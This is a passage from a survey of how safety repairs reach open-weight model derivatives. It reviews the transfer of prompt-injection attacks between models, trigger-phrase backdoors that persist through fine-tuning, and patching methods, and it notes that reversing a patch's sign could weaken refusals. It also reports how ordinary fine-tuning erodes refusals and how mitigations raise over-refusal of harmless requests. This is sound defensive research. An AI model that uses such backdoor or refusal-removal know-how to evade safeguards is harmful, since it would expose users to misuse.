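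Models from the same developer can also share weaknesses when neither is derived from the other. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took attack prompts developed on Qwen3-4B and tested them on other models. The prompts succeeded in about 22 to 36 percent of trials on larger Qwen3 models, but in fewer than 2 percent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used only tasks on which the attack had already worked against Qwen3-4B, so these figures measure how well the attack transfers rather than its overall success rate.

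Derivatives don't always inherit such weaknesses. *Snare* (2026) reports that attack prompts developed on a base model often stopped working once the model had an adapter, although Qwen-2.5-7B and Vicuna-13B showed no consistent improvement. The adapters seem to have been part of a defense against these attacks, so an adapter trained for another purpose, such as legal writing, would probably give less protection.

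Retraining a base model to resist these prompts protects only the new version. The old weights remain available, and attackers can keep using them to develop prompts against the old derivatives.

The publisher of a derivative may not know that the model has a hidden behavior to repair. Someone upstream can train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears, as Goel and colleagues did with their test models. A quantized copy would probably keep the behavior, since quantization is meant to change the model as little as possible. Ordinary fine-tuning may also leave it in place, because the new training data is unlikely to contain the trigger phrase. These expectations are based on how the methods work, not on measured rates of inheritance. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites two methods for repairing planted triggers after release, Mudjacking and Patcher,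 but a publisher would have to suspect a trigger before trying either.

### Why a derivative can't simply pull a fix

Git combines two edited copies of a file with a three-way merge, which compares each copy with the last version they shared. If a line changed in only one copy, Git keeps that change, so a person has to settle only the lines that changed in both.

The closest equivalent for models is to work out what fine-tuning changed and add it to the repaired base:

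W_new_child = W_new_base + (W_old_child − W_old_base)

The part in parentheses is D, the difference that fine-tuning made. Both the fine-tuning and the developer's new training can change every weight, so almost every weight could be a conflict under Git's rule, but adding D ignores these conflicts.

A toy model with two weights shows what can go wrong. It multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. The old base has weights (1, 4), so it multiplies inputs by 4. Fine-tuning changes the weights to (2, 4), which doubles the output. D is therefore (1, 0).

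Suppose the developer releases a slightly different base, (1.1, 4), which multiplies inputs by 4.4. Adding D gives (2.1, 4), which multiplies them by 8.4. Fully doubling the new base's output would give 8.8, so most of the fine-tuning carries over.

Now suppose the developer trains the new base from scratch and gets (4, 1). It multiplies inputs by 4, exactly as the old base did. But adding D gives (5, 1), which multiplies them by only 5, so most of the effect of fine-tuning is gone. The same change has a different effect because the two bases' weights are arranged differently, and you can't tell this from the addition itself.

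The formula also requires the exact old base and a new base of the same shape. A publisher who knows only that a model is "based on Llama" can't calculate D.

Quantized copies, which made up 19 percent of the derivatives in the February 2026 network, mostly avoid these problems because their publishers can quantize the repaired base. The publisher of a merge would first need repaired versions of its parent models.

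### Experiments with moving fine-tuning to a new base

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025), Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, two closely related models with 8 billion parameters. Meta had released each as a raw model and as a version trained to follow instructions. The researchers subtracted the raw 3.0 model's parameters from those of its instruction-trained version and added the difference to the raw 3.1 model. This raised its score on an instruction-following test from 36.4 to 83.3 percent, slightly above the 80.5 percent of Meta's own instruction-trained 3.1.

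The results were less impressive on a set of difficult math problems. Adding the old fine-tuning raised the raw 3.1 model's score from 19.3 to 29.9 percent, close to the instruction-trained 3.0's 28.8 percent but far below the 50.3 percent scored by Meta's instruction-trained 3.1. The transfer carried over roughly the benefit of the old fine-tuning, without the improvements Meta had made since. A publisher who moves old fine-tuning to a new base is likely to get a similar result.

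Another test was closer to an independent publisher's situation. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-trained 3.0 model separately on Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added the weight changes from each fine-tuning to the instruction-trained 3.1 model. Scores on a knowledge test rose from 27.6 to 32.3 percent in Malagasy and from 27.7 to 43.2 percent in Turkish. In Sinhala, where the new model was already better than the old fine-tune, the score fell slightly, from 33.0 to 32.3 percent.

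The formula failed badly when the bases were further apart. Lin and colleagues took five versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in its training, fine-tuned each on the same math data, and transferred the resulting weight changes between them. The table shows the final version's accuracy on grade-school math problems.

| Fine-tuning added to the final version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
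| From 300,000 steps into the first training stage | 19.6% |
| From 600,000 steps into the first stage | 17.3% |
| From the end of the first stage | 70.3% |
| From the middle of the second stage | 77.1% |
| Fine-tuning done directly on the final version | 75.5% |

All five versions came from one training run and had the same architecture, yet applying the two earliest changes made the final model far worse. Lin and colleagues found that transfer works best between models that are "linearly connected," which roughly means that models with weights on the straight line between the two also work well. Another round of fine-tuning raised the two worst results to almost 79 percent, but it required the training data and hardware that the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

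Reusing an adapter on an updated base model causes similar problems. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on additional data, then reused an adapter made for the original model. On sorting newsgroup posts by topic, adding the weight changes from the update and the adapter at full strength gave 35.6 percent accuracy. Scaling the update's changes by 0.6 and the adapter's by 1.9 raised accuracy to 77.2 percent.

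The best proportions differed on another test, so a publisher would have to search for them each time. The search also optimizes only for accuracy on the adapter's own task, so it could weaken a safety repair in the base model's update without anyone noticing.

Retraining every adapter is more reliable but takes a lot of computing time for a company that has many. Xu and colleagues estimate that updating 2,000 adapters would take about 8,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or four hours each. Their method starts training from a scaled combination of the old changes. It restored the required accuracy up to 8.9 times faster than the methods they compared it with.

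The simple formula may not work at all if the new base has a different architecture or was trained separately. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) explains that the weights of such models may not correspond directly. Its method tries to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning on a model's internal values instead of copying the weight changes. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) and *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describe other ways to move fine-tuning between separately trained bases. According to *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026), these approaches generally need extra information, such as a known mapping between the models or calibration data.

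Porting a change is therefore possible, most easily between closely related models. However, Lin and colleagues tested knowledge, math and instruction-following, not safety. A publisher who moved old fine-tuning to a repaired base would still have to check that the repair had survived.

### Patches for existing derivatives

A patch that works on derivatives as they are could avoid these difficulties. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained a short prefix, a set of numbers placed before every input, to make a model behave more like a safer one. The prefix increased Llama 2's parameter count by only 0.003 percent. They report improvements in toxicity, bias and refusal of harmful requests comparable to those of models with stronger safety training.

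A company that runs a model for its customers could attach such a prefix, or filter requests and answers, without changing the weights. This would protect all its customers at once, but not people who download the model and run it without the prefix or filter.

The Safety Direction Adapter, which Han and Takahashi introduced in November 2026, is a patch for the weights themselves. It is intended for people who want to use a derivative whose safety training has weakened but can't retrain it. The process has three steps:

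1. Extract a safety direction from the base. The researchers give the safety-trained base model harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal values at the end of each one. They subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v. In the main version, they calculate a separate direction for each layer.
2. Make the patch. For selected weight matrices W, they calculate ΔW = λv(vᵀW), where λ controls the strength.
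3. Apply the patch. They add ΔW to the matching weights of any derivative of the same base.

The term vᵀW gives the component of a matrix's output along v. The researchers set λ to 0.2 for small models, which strengthens that component by 20 percent and leaves the rest unchanged. Extracting the direction from a small model takes one or two minutes on a single Nvidia V100 chip, and the same direction works for the whole family. The patch is an adapter, so users can remove it.

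Han and Takahashi tested the patch on 20 models from four families, using 15 public benchmarks. One model was the raw Llama 3.2 1B, and the others were derivatives. The table shows the average change in each score, in percentage points, with improvements as positive numbers.

| Family and number of models | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
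|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (8) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (4) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (4) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (4) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

In the smallest Llama family, the patch raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the base model's 55.8. But patched models in every family refused more harmless requests, and the increase was largest in the two families of larger models. At 27 billion parameters, the losses slightly outweighed the gains when all four scores counted equally.

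The patch also isn't clearly better than an earlier method, RESTA. RESTA compares a safety-trained model with a copy researchers have made unsafe, and adds part of the difference to each derivative. On the smallest Llama models, both methods raised the average of the four scores by 2.3 points. RESTA improved safety less, by 5.9 points, but it made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests.

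One patch doesn't suit every derivative in a family. Three of the eight smallest Llama models got worse overall, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. For one of these, replacing the harmless prompts from step 1 with more general instructions turned a loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. Each derivative therefore needs testing before and after a family-wide patch, which makes the patch somewhat less convenient.

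The exact gains are also uncertain. Three AI models judged the responses and agreed unanimously on only 22.4 percent of them. Relying on a single judge could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. In some cases the judges' verdict changed even though the two answers began almost identically. The researchers took the prompts for extraction and testing from the same benchmarks, though they didn't reuse individual prompts. They also didn't test attackers who adapt to the patch. Publishing the patch carries some risk, because reversing its sign could weaken a model's refusals.

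The results make it plausible that one small patch can improve refusals across many derivatives. But this patch strengthens refusals in general rather than repairing a specific flaw, so it is more like a stricter security setting than a bug fix.

### Finding the models that need a repair

Open-weight models do not appear to have a widely used equivalent of CVE numbers. News of the Phi-4 repair spread through a blog post, a pull request and a user's message, none of which gave the fault an identifier that the publishers of other derivatives could look up.

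The CVE list can cover faults in the programs that run models, but flaws in weights are harder to fit into it. A software advisory usually lists the affected versions, but a developer whose model is vulnerable to adversarial prompts can't tell from a fine-tune's name whether it still has the weakness, and may not know all the prompts that work.

*HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) suggests using family trees to find models that may share a flaw. A program would start at the flawed model, follow the recorded links to its direct derivatives, then follow theirs, until it ran out of links. Each model it found would still need testing, since a derivative may have lost the flaw or received a repair.

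The list would be badly incomplete. Only 50,156 of the 1.8 million models on Hugging Face, or 2.79 percent, provided a model tree in June 2025. Rahman and colleagues also searched web pages and model descriptions for links, but their final network of 334,020 models still covered less than a fifth of the total. Some of the missing models don't matter, because nearly 400,000 repositories were empty. But the site was gaining about 3,800 models a day, so any list would soon need updating.

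A site such as Hugging Face could use the list to attach warnings or remove files. Neither step would repair copies people had already downloaded, and the site couldn't easily reach users who got the model from somewhere else.

### How many users a new release reaches

A developer can repair a model by changing the files in its existing repository, as Microsoft did with Phi-4, or by releasing a new version. Most people who download the model afterwards get the changed files, but a new version helps only those who switch to it.

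Download counts suggest that many people are slow to switch to newer models. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face's 25 most downloaded models in the August report included none published in 2026 and 13 from 2022. A repair available only in a 2026 release would not have reached people downloading those 25 models.

But this list is a better guide to old software pipelines than to chatbots. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, and automated systems probably account for many of those downloads. It converts text into numbers for uses such as search, so it has no refusals to repair.

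Interest in most new models fades much sooner. Hugging Face (2026) put the average period of engagement with an open model at about six weeks. The few models that stay heavily downloaded for longer have become part of working systems that people are reluctant to change. A safety repair issued three months after a model's release may therefore come after many publishers of derivatives have moved on to other models.

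These figures allow only a rough estimate for language models. On OpenRouter, Meta's models fell within a year from over a third of open-model use to outside the top ten, so a new release could plausibly reach most users of hosted models in about the same time. People who build on downloaded models move more slowly, as Llama's continuing share of new derivatives shows. In its first six months, a repaired release probably reaches a minority of the people who run their own copies, and a smaller share of those who use someone else's derivative.

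### Testing the patch predictions

If models follow the pattern of software forks, maintained copies should receive fixes late. Template and tokenizer fixes fit this pattern because, as in software, each publisher has to notice a correction and copy it. But the evidence is a handful of cases, most of them involving publishers who were active enough to respond, so we can't use it to estimate a typical delay or how many derivatives never received a fix.

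For flaws in weights, the prediction is probably too optimistic. The publisher of a fine-tune has no reliable way to port a repair from a distant base, and retraining on a new base effectively produces a new model. Many derivatives will therefore probably never receive the repair, even if their publishers are still active. The OLMo experiment supports the related prediction that porting gets harder as versions diverge. Failed ports are also harder to spot than in software, where a merge conflict or compile error often reveals the problem.

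The prediction that users stay with unrepaired copies has only indirect support. Old models remain in use, but download counts don't show which copies have a known flaw. A direct test would choose one safety repair to a base model, then check a year later which of a sample of its derivatives still had the flaw and how many people were downloading those.

Users of abandoned models have one advantage over most users of abandoned software. If they run a derivative of a known base, they can add a filter or a general safety patch without help from the derivative's publisher, though they still have to test whether it works on that model. Users of tokio-tar, the abandoned library in the TARmageddon case, needed a programmer to repair that particular flaw or switch to another library.

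## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training

A software fork keeps its upstream's security checks until a programmer edits or deletes them, but fine-tuning a model on any subject can weaken its safety training by changing the weights that make it refuse harmful requests.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on common instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibit. Both models gave more harmful answers than before, though the increase was smaller than after training on deliberately harmful data. The researchers suggested that a model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that data that rewards helpfulness may make it less cautious. They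 worried most about publishers who don't notice the change, such as a developer who turns a safe model into a tutor for high school students and never retests its refusals.

### What later tests confirmed and narrowed

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Alpaca data on newer models, training either all the weights or only an adapter. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

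| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful requests answered | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B: harmful requests answered | Qwen2.5 7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 100 examples, adapter | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, adapter | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

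The results from training all weights confirm the 2023 finding, but the training settings seem to have been harsh. MMLU questions have four options, so a score of 28 percent is close to guessing, and few publishers would release a model that had lost so much knowledge. The adapter results are probably a better guide to real derivatives. Training an adapter on 100 examples didn't weaken refusals at all, while training one on 5,000 weakened Llama's badly and Qwen's only slightly.

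How much fine-tuning weakens safety training also depends on the subject of the training data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B safety training, then fine-tuned copies of it on three harmless tasks. The copy trained to solve math problems answered 66.0 percent of harmful requests and the copy trained to write code answered 46.4 percent, but the copy trained to classify movie reviews answered only 6.2 percent.

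Small differences in safety scores between models may be noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models. Safety scores shifted, often substantially, with the random seed used in training and with the temperature, which controls how random each answer is. One test of one fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about how its training method affects safety.

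### Refusals are only one part of safety

Most of these experiments measure how often a model answers harmful requests, not other traits such as honesty. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon could still invent medical facts.

A drop in refusals can also be partly an improvement, because some of the refused requests are harmless. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested Llama-3-8B on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original model refused 72.4 percent of them, and after three ordinary fine-tunes it refused an average of 12.3 percent. Refusals barely changed on an easier set of harmless requests. But the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 5.8 to 33.5 percent.

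False training data can affect refusals as well. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, fine-tuned an adapter for Llama-3.2-3B on bad medical advice. The model's average harmfulness score rose from 1.11 to 2.46 on a five-point scale, although the test covered other kinds of harm. This suggests that separate safety properties can weaken together, but it doesn't show whether training on accurate, harmless data makes a model less honest.

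### Drift toward harmful weights

One explanation for the loss is that ordinary training moves the weights partly in the same direction as harmful training would. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tested this on Qwen3-8B. They first fine-tuned a copy on harmful examples and subtracted the original weights, which gave a "danger direction," V. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and measured how far its weights had moved along V at each training step t:

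p(t) = (W_t − W_0)·V / |V|

Early in training, the model's drift, p, rose quickly from 0 to about 6, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1. Wang and colleagues also trained another copy of the model to prefer safe answers and used it to define a "safety direction." The fine-tuned model's movement along this direction stayed near zero throughout. The researchers conclude that a model tolerates moderate drift but loses its safety training rapidly beyond some point.

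Pushing the original weights straight along the danger direction also made the model less safe, so the direction does affect safety. It is less clear that drift in this direction caused the loss of safety during ordinary training. Harmful examples and Dolly examples both teach a model to do what the user asks, so fine-tuning on either may move the weights in partly the same direction. Measuring drift toward a second harmless fine-tune would show how much of the overlap is specific to harm.

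### The curvature argument

Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can start out in a harmless direction and still curve into one that affects safety. This would explain how an unrelated fine-tune can weaken safety training, even though it should almost never move along the sensitive directions if there are only a few of them among billions of weights.

Their argument has three main conditions:

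1. Safety is sensitive to changes in only a few directions, and even small movements along those directions do a lot of damage.
2. The first training step has almost no component along them.
3. The fine-tuning objective is curved in a way that turns later steps toward them.

A toy model with two weights, x and y, shows how fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Only changes to y affect safety. Both weights start at 0, and training increases x + xy. At first, changing y alone doesn't affect this objective, so training increases only x. As x grows, increasing y also raises the objective, so training starts to increase y too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. If the safety loss is y², it is about t⁴/4, so doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the loss by 16, from 0.000025 to 0.0004.

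The general version works the same way. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, H the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, and F the matrix that describes how sensitive the model's safe answers are to each change in the weights. Early in training, the total change in the weights is

Δ ≈ −tg + (t²/2)Hg

and the safety loss is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The first term of Δ has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so the movement there comes from the second term and grows with t². Squaring it gives a loss that grows with t⁴. If γ is the strength of the turn toward the sensitive directions, the loss is at least about γ²t⁴/8.

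The proof assumes that the original model already gives ideal answers to safety prompts, though Springer and colleagues say that weaker assumptions would suffice. It also covers only the beginning of training, since no safety score can keep falling with the fourth power of time. Even in that period, error terms weaken the bound. If the first step has a small component ε along the sensitive directions, the bound guarantees nothing until t exceeds about 2ε/γ. Another error term grows with the cube of the distance the weights have moved. That distance is roughly proportional to t at first, so this term could outweigh t⁴ when t is small.

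The main experiments show that sensitivity lies mostly in a few directions, as the first condition requires. They also show that a measure of overlap with those directions separates most dangerous datasets from safe ones when all the weights are trained. The measure didn't clearly separate them for adapters, which outnumber full fine-tunes on Hugging Face. The main experiments don't test the fourth-power law. Springer and colleagues call the loss inevitable under their conditions and report that all fine-tuning made models more harmful. But two of their Llama adapters, one trained on dialogue summaries and the other on math, scored 1.10 for harmfulness, compared with 1.11 before training.

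### The routing account

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests mostly intact but breaks the link between recognizing such a request and refusing it. They call this link "routing" and locate it mainly in the last layers of the network.

They support this with several measurements on a Llama model that they had given extra safety training. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the model's refusals were 11.2 times more sensitive to changes in one part of the last layer, while the equivalent figure for a science quiz was 1.2. They also translated the model's internal state after each layer into likely next words. In the later layers, words of refusal still became more likely, but words of agreement now became even more likely.

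In another test, the researchers copied the internal state after the last layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing. That state almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would restore most of the preference wherever in the network the damage occurred. Copying the state from earlier layers had less effect, which suggests that the damage was in the later layers.

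The best evidence for routing may be how easily refusals return, since a model that had lost the ability to recognize harmful requests would probably need more than an opening phrase or a few examples to start refusing them again. When the researchers started each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry," the share of harmful requests answered fell from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in one model and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in another, without any change to the weights. After a 100-example fine-tune, ten safety examples reduced that share to zero.

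### Where the explanations disagree

All three accounts fit the observation that a small change to the weights can make a model refuse far less often. They differ on how sensitive a safety-trained model is before fine-tuning. In the curvature argument, it starts out highly sensitive to weight changes in certain directions. Guo and colleagues instead found that safety training made refusals about 100 times less sensitive in most layers, and that some sensitivity returned only after the harmless fine-tuning.

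This measurement may be misleading, however, because it uses the training signal on example refusals from the same dataset used for safety training. A model that has already learned those refusals has little left to correct, so its measured sensitivity would be low almost automatically. For the same reason, the later rise in sensitivity could be a result of losing refusals rather than the cause.

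The timing also differs. The curvature argument predicts that movement starts slowly and speeds up, but Wang and colleagues saw it start fast and slow down. Their result doesn't clearly contradict the theory, because they tracked a single danger direction, which may not match the theory's sensitive directions.

Researchers also dispute how much the choice of training examples matters. Earlier work blamed examples whose gradients conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, and the model still answered 52.7 percent of harmful requests, compared with 76.2 percent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. When they ranked the examples a second way, it answered 66.7 percent. Careful selection therefore seems to reduce the damage but not prevent it.

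No simple internal measurement can yet replace testing a model's behavior. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a direction in Mistral-7B's internal values that is associated with refusing. Ordinary fine-tuning and a method that strengthened refusals rotated this direction by similar amounts, to cosines of 0.74 and 0.72 with the original. Yet the model with ordinary fine-tuning answered 69.6 percent of harmful requests, while the model with strengthened refusals answered 1.0 percent.

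### Tests of published derivatives

The experiments described so far used models that researchers had fine-tuned themselves. Han and Takahashi tested models that other people had published, before applying their safety patch, and compared each with the official model for its family. The table shows the change in each score in percentage points, and positive numbers are improvements. The types are based partly on the models' names.

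| Model | Type | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 1B family** | | | | |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Ordinary | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Ordinary | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Ordinary | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Ordinary | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Ordinary | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
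| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Unclear | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Abliterated | Refusals removed on purpose | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Raw model | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 |
| **Qwen3 1.7B family** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Ordinary | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | Ordinary | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Ordinary | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |
| hh_harmful | Harmful training data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |

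Han and Takahashi report that refusal of harmful requests fell by an average of 4.9 points in the Llama family and rose by 0.7 in Qwen. The Llama average includes the raw model, which Meta never trained to follow instructions, and the model whose publisher removed refusals on purpose. Across the eight derivatives that look ordinary, the average change is very close to zero, though individual changes range from −13.5 to +18.5 points. Aegis-SFT-DPO is hard to classify because its name matches a dataset from which Wang and colleagues took harmful examples, but its publisher may have had a different aim. Counting it as ordinary makes the average a loss of 1.6 points.

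An average near zero doesn't mean ordinary fine-tuning is safe. The two intentionally unsafe derivatives lost only 1.9 and 2.7 points, less than several ordinary ones, so the test may not be sensitive enough to detect a real loss of safety training. The official Llama model scored only 55.8 out of 100, so its derivatives had less room to fall. The clearest decline was in knowledge and reasoning, where all 12 models did worse than the official one. Every Qwen derivative also refused more harmless requests.

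The sample is also small and unusual. Han and Takahashi started with about 2,700 derivatives of four base models, used a language model to score their documentation, and chose a varied set from those with the highest scores. This would have excluded casual uploads with empty model cards.

Studies with more models tend not to measure how much safety published derivatives lose by accident. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) collected records for 834,963 Hugging Face models and found 49,982 with a valid adapter settings file. It used these records to choose common base models, adapter methods and datasets for its own safety tests. Testing a random sample of several hundred published derivatives, each alongside its actual parent, would give a better estimate of accidental safety loss.

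### Several rounds of fine-tuning

Small losses might add up over several generations of derivatives. Suppose that a model refuses 100 test requests and that each fine-tune breaks a random 10 percent of the refusals that remain. This is a toy calculation, not a measurement:

100 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 66

After four rounds, about 66 of the refusals are left, provided the losses are independent. If every round breaks the same 10 fragile refusals, 90 survive. If the rounds change the weights enough that safety suddenly fails, far fewer than 66 may survive. A later round could also restore some refusals by accident.

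Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran a real version of this test by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they merged each adapter into the weights before training the next. They repeated this for all six task orders. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered after the first, second and third tasks.

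| Order of tasks | Llama-3-8B (5.8% at start) | Mistral-7B (52.1% at start) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4, 30.4, 43.3 | 59.2, 72.5, 76.2 |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4, 22.1, 19.6 | 65.4, 72.9, 57.9 |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7, 30.4, 52.1 | 68.3, 66.2, 74.6 |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4, 34.6, 33.8 | 59.2, 75.0, 73.8 |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7, 38.8, 24.6 | 68.3, 75.8, 67.1 |
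| Science, code, summaries | 10.4, 22.1, 27.9 | 65.4, 62.5, 62.5 |

Every sequence left the model less safe than it started, but usually by less than compounding the losses from each task would predict. If each task always removed the same share of the remaining safe responses as it did when it came first, Llama would end up answering about 50 percent of harmful requests in every order, and Mistral about 80 percent. The actual rate was lower in 11 of the 12 sequences. In all four sequences that ended with code, the code training made the model safer than it was after the previous task.

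The order of fine-tuning also made a large difference. Fine-tuning on science questions first raised Llama's figure only to 10.4 percent, but the sequences that ended with science questions finished at 43.3 and 52.1 percent. The effect of a fine-tune therefore depends on what earlier publishers did to the model, and a training recipe tested on the official base may give a different result on a derivative.

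The number of rounds may matter less than the total amount of training, though not for every model. When the researchers split a 5,000-example code dataset into three successive fine-tunes, Llama's figure rose by 22.9 points, similar to the 24.6 points from a single round on 5,000 code examples. Mistral's rose by 17.5 points with three rounds and 7.1 with one.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report a steadier decline over five rounds of fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn, and its safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and then 24.9. The model lost 14 percent of its remaining score in the first round, 29 percent in the third and about 24 percent in the fifth. The order of the tasks made little difference in their three-task experiments.

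Their score calls for caution because it averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias. Even if the original model refused every harmful request, its other two scores must have averaged at least 87 at the start, and they can have averaged at most 37 by the end. The first figure implies a starting truthfulness score of at least 74, which seems high for this model. The results support the idea that losses can accumulate, but are a poor basis for estimating how many refusals disappear per generation.

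Both experiments used only fine-tuning, but real lineages also include merges and quantized copies, which could behave differently. For instance, averaging a weakened model's weights with those of a safer relative might restore some refusals, so the number of generations since the official base is a poor measure of how unsafe a derivative is. Long chains are also uncommon, since few derivatives have a recorded derivative of their own.

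### Keeping refusals during fine-tuning

Publishers can reduce the loss by including safety in the new training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two ways to do this, both of which mix 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 ordinary ones. The first trains the model on written answers, including refusals of harmful requests. The second, a form of distillation, trains it to keep the word probabilities that the original model gave for the same examples. Their full training objective is

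L = L_task + βL_answers + αL_match

where L_task measures errors on the new task, L_answers measures departures from the written answers, and L_match measures departures from the original model's outputs. Setting α or β to 0 turns off that part. The table shows averages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
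|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Written answers nearly eliminated harmful responses, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests in a deliberately difficult test. Matching mostly preserved the original model's behavior, including its faults, so Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. Neither method noticeably reduced scores on the new tasks, so a publisher who checked only those scores would miss the increase in unnecessary refusals.

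The ratio of harmful to harmless requests in the safety examples affects this tradeoff. The main mix was 70 percent harmful and 30 percent harmless. In two Mistral tests, an even mix lowered the refusal rate on difficult harmless requests by 11 to 15 points but raised the rate of answering harmful requests by 1 to 6 points.

Alssum and colleagues tested six methods from continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. These are the results for Llama-2-7B after training on math problems, and each method's most notable drawback.

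| Method | Harmful requests answered | Math problems solved | Notable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | Most refusals lost |
| DER: matches stored outputs | 0.5% | 22.0% | Needs safety examples |
| Refresh: replays examples and partly unlearns | 0.2% | 22.0% | Movie-review accuracy fell from 95.4% to 87.3% |
| A-GEM: blocks updates that worsen safety | 0.9% | 22.6% | Needs safety examples |
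| LwF: keeps internal values close to the original | 2.7% | 20.4% | Lowest math score |
| EWC: limits changes to important weights | 44.8% | 23.8% | Coding score fell from 20.7% to 8.5% |
| MagMax: merges safety and task changes | 16.0% | 22.8% | Coding score fell from 20.7% to 14.6% |

DER and A-GEM gave the best balance when the new training data was harmless. Alssum and colleagues measured unnecessary refusals in a harder test, in which 10 percent of the new data was harmful. Models trained with DER refused 9 to 16 percent of harmless requests, depending on the task, compared with 1 to 3 percent for LwF and about 1 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. However, the models given ordinary fine-tuning also answered most harmful requests. Each experiment covered only one new task, and the researchers had done the original safety training themselves, so the results may not carry over to a commercial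 model after several rounds of fine-tuning.

Guo, Wu and Yiu designed their method for successive fine-tunes. It identifies the directions in an adapter's weights that affect safety most, and mostly blocks training from moving along them. It also checks refusals after each task and adds a short round of safety training if refusals have dropped too far. After three tasks, the combined safety score was 85.2, compared with 43.6 for ordinary fine-tuning, and the average score on the new tasks was 1.3 points lower. Each training step took about 18 percent longer, and finding the directions took another 12 minutes per task. The doubts about their safety score apply to this comparison too.

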